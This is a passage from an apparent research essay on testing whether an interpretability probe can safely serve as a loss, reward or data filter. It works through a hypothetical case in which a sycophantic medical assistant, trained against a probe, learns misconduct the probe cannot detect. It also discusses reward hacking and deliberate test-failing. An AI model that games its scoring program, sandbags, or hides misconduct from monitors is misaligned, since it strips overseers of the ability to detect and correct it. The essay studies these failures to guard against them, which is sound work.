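| 6. Some probes, other readers and data never enter training | Hidden misconduct looks the same as good conduct | Proposed by Schoen and in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* |
| 7. A fresh probe works after training, including on new kinds of input | The model has become harder to monitor | The fresh probe is proposed in the same post; the new kinds of input are inferred |

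A developer can run the first three tests before training the model. The last test needs a baseline, so the developer should also fit the same kind of fresh probe before training. Otherwise, a low AUROC after training could reflect a weakness that existed before it.

Independent judgement of conduct is probably the most important of the seven and the hardest to arrange. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a model that fails a test on purpose can give answers that look identical to those of a model that fails by mistake. Some conduct is easier to label, such as when an agent tampers with the program that scores its work and can later report that it knew this was against the rules. Developers would do well to choose behaviour like this to train on first.

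Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* reaches a similar view for a different reason. It argues that people will only take strong action on evidence of behaviour they can understand. Internal readings are useful for finding that behaviour, for example by identifying an input on which the model does something plainly bad.

Training two probes and setting one aside isn't enough for the sixth test, because probes trained on the same examples may well miss the same misconduct, even at different layers. A developer can check for this by training the model against one probe in a small run, then measuring how well the other detects the misconduct that remains.

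### A probe with an AUROC of 0.97

In a hypothetical case, a developer has an assistant that answers medical questions. When a user states a mistaken view, the assistant gives in and agrees 20% of the time. A reviewer labels each response by comparing it with the model's answers to the same question asked neutrally. This comparison is too slow to do during training, so the developer fits a linear probe to 4,000 labelled responses. The probe's AUROC on held-out responses is 0.97.

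A word-counting classifier scores 0.78 on the same responses, and a probe on a similar model that only reads them scores 0.86. The developer's probe clearly outperforms both, so it passes the first test.

The developer then tries 12 ways of phrasing the user's claim. The probe's AUROC is at least 0.93 for 11 of them but only 0.71 when the user claims to be a doctor. The developer adds examples of the doctor claim and refits the probe. Its AUROC is then at least 0.92 on five phrasings not used to fit it and still 0.97 overall, so the refitted probe passes the second test.

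It fails the third test. Subtracting the probe's weights from the activations lowers the rate of giving in from 20% to 18% on 1,000 questions, but so does subtracting a random direction of the same length. The developer therefore keeps the score out of the loss and instead tries using it in a short pilot run to reduce the reward for flagged responses.

The developer first sets the threshold at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the scores of good and bad responses are normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 catches 63% of the bad ones at that threshold. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate has risen to 6%, so with about 800 good responses in every 1,000, the number wrongly penalised rises from 8 to 48. The developer restarts the pilot, this time resetting the threshold every ten steps, which keeps the rate near 1%.

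Reviewers who can't see the scores label 1,000 new responses at each of three points in the new run.

| Step | Responses the probe flags | Responses that give in | Share of those that the probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 20% | 63% |
| 40 | 5.0% | 11% | 37% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 16% | 7% |

The last column follows from the others. At step 100, 84% of responses are good and the probe flags 1% of those, which accounts for 0.84 of the 2.0 points. The other 1.16 points are correct flags, which catch about 7% of the responses that give in (16% of the total). Between steps 40 and 100, the score kept improving while conduct got worse, and the remaining misconduct was mostly of a kind the probe couldn't detect.

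The developer had also built a second probe from different examples and kept it out of training. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 at the start to 0.91 at step 40 and 0.70 at step 100, which matches the reviewers' warning. A new probe fitted at step 40 scored 0.95 on mistaken medical claims but only 0.68 on flattery about users' essays, a kind of input not tested before. A probe fitted before training scored 0.69 on flattery, so the pilot hadn't caused that weakness.

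The developer can conclude only that 40 steps of this reward cut the rate of giving in to mistaken medical claims by nearly half. Even that result needs checking on a new sample of labelled responses, because the developer picked step 40 for its low rate and part of the drop may be luck. The pilot gives no evidence that the model flatters people less, and its results count against training for longer. It also doesn't show whether the probe was worth using, since the developer already had 4,000 labelled responses and could have trained on them directly with DPO. If DPO works equally well, training on the probe risks making it less reliable for monitoring without any benefit.

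### Different demands for a loss, a reward and data selection

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues for treating a probe's score differently in a loss than in a reward. Reward hacking probably involves many parts of a model, so when a linear probe's score is in the loss, shifting the activations along one direction is easier than changing the behaviour. When the score is in the reward, training can only select among responses the model already writes. If 16 of 32 responses cheat and the probe is accurate, almost all the unflagged responses are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty.

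This is convincing for the first few updates, but undetected cheats could eventually outnumber honest responses. Suppose the probe misses one cheat in 20, and there is then one cheat for every 20 honest responses among those it doesn't flag. If cheating also earns more reward on the task itself, and each round of training multiplies that ratio by 1.5, undetected cheats outnumber honest responses after eight rounds. A commenter on Nanda's post expects a reward to do more damage than a loss, because what the model learns under a reward might also defeat other probes, whereas a gradient through one probe would mostly defeat only that probe. Nanda says nobody knows and researchers should run the experiment.

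A signal needs to pass all seven tests before it is used as a loss. The third test matters most because the gradient follows the probe's weights. The developer should expect to refit the probe during training.

A signal that predicts behaviour without causing it may be enough for a reward, so failing the third test doesn't rule it out. But as with confidence rewards, a high AUROC across many prompts doesn't show that the signal can rank several responses to the same prompt. The developer should measure AUROC among responses to the same prompt, and measure it again on the responses the model writes later in training.

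Using a signal to select training data requires less evidence. The developer scores the original model's responses once, before training, so they don't need to measure drift or know whether the direction affects behaviour. Accuracy at the extremes matters more than overall AUROC, because preference pairs use the highest and lowest scores. Training on the selected data still changes the model, so the developer has to check its behaviour, held-out readers and fresh probes afterwards. How the developer handles flagged responses also matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists discarding and penalising them as options, and says that penalising them is likely to teach misconduct that is hard to detect.

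A signal that fails these tests can still be used to monitor training. In the method described in a comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, the developer tracks a signal for reward hacking and stops training when it starts to rise. The developer then finds and fixes the tasks on which the model had begun to cheat, returns to a checkpoint from before the cheating, and resumes training. The model could still learn a form of cheating that the signal misses, but only by chance, since the signal is never part of the loss or the reward.
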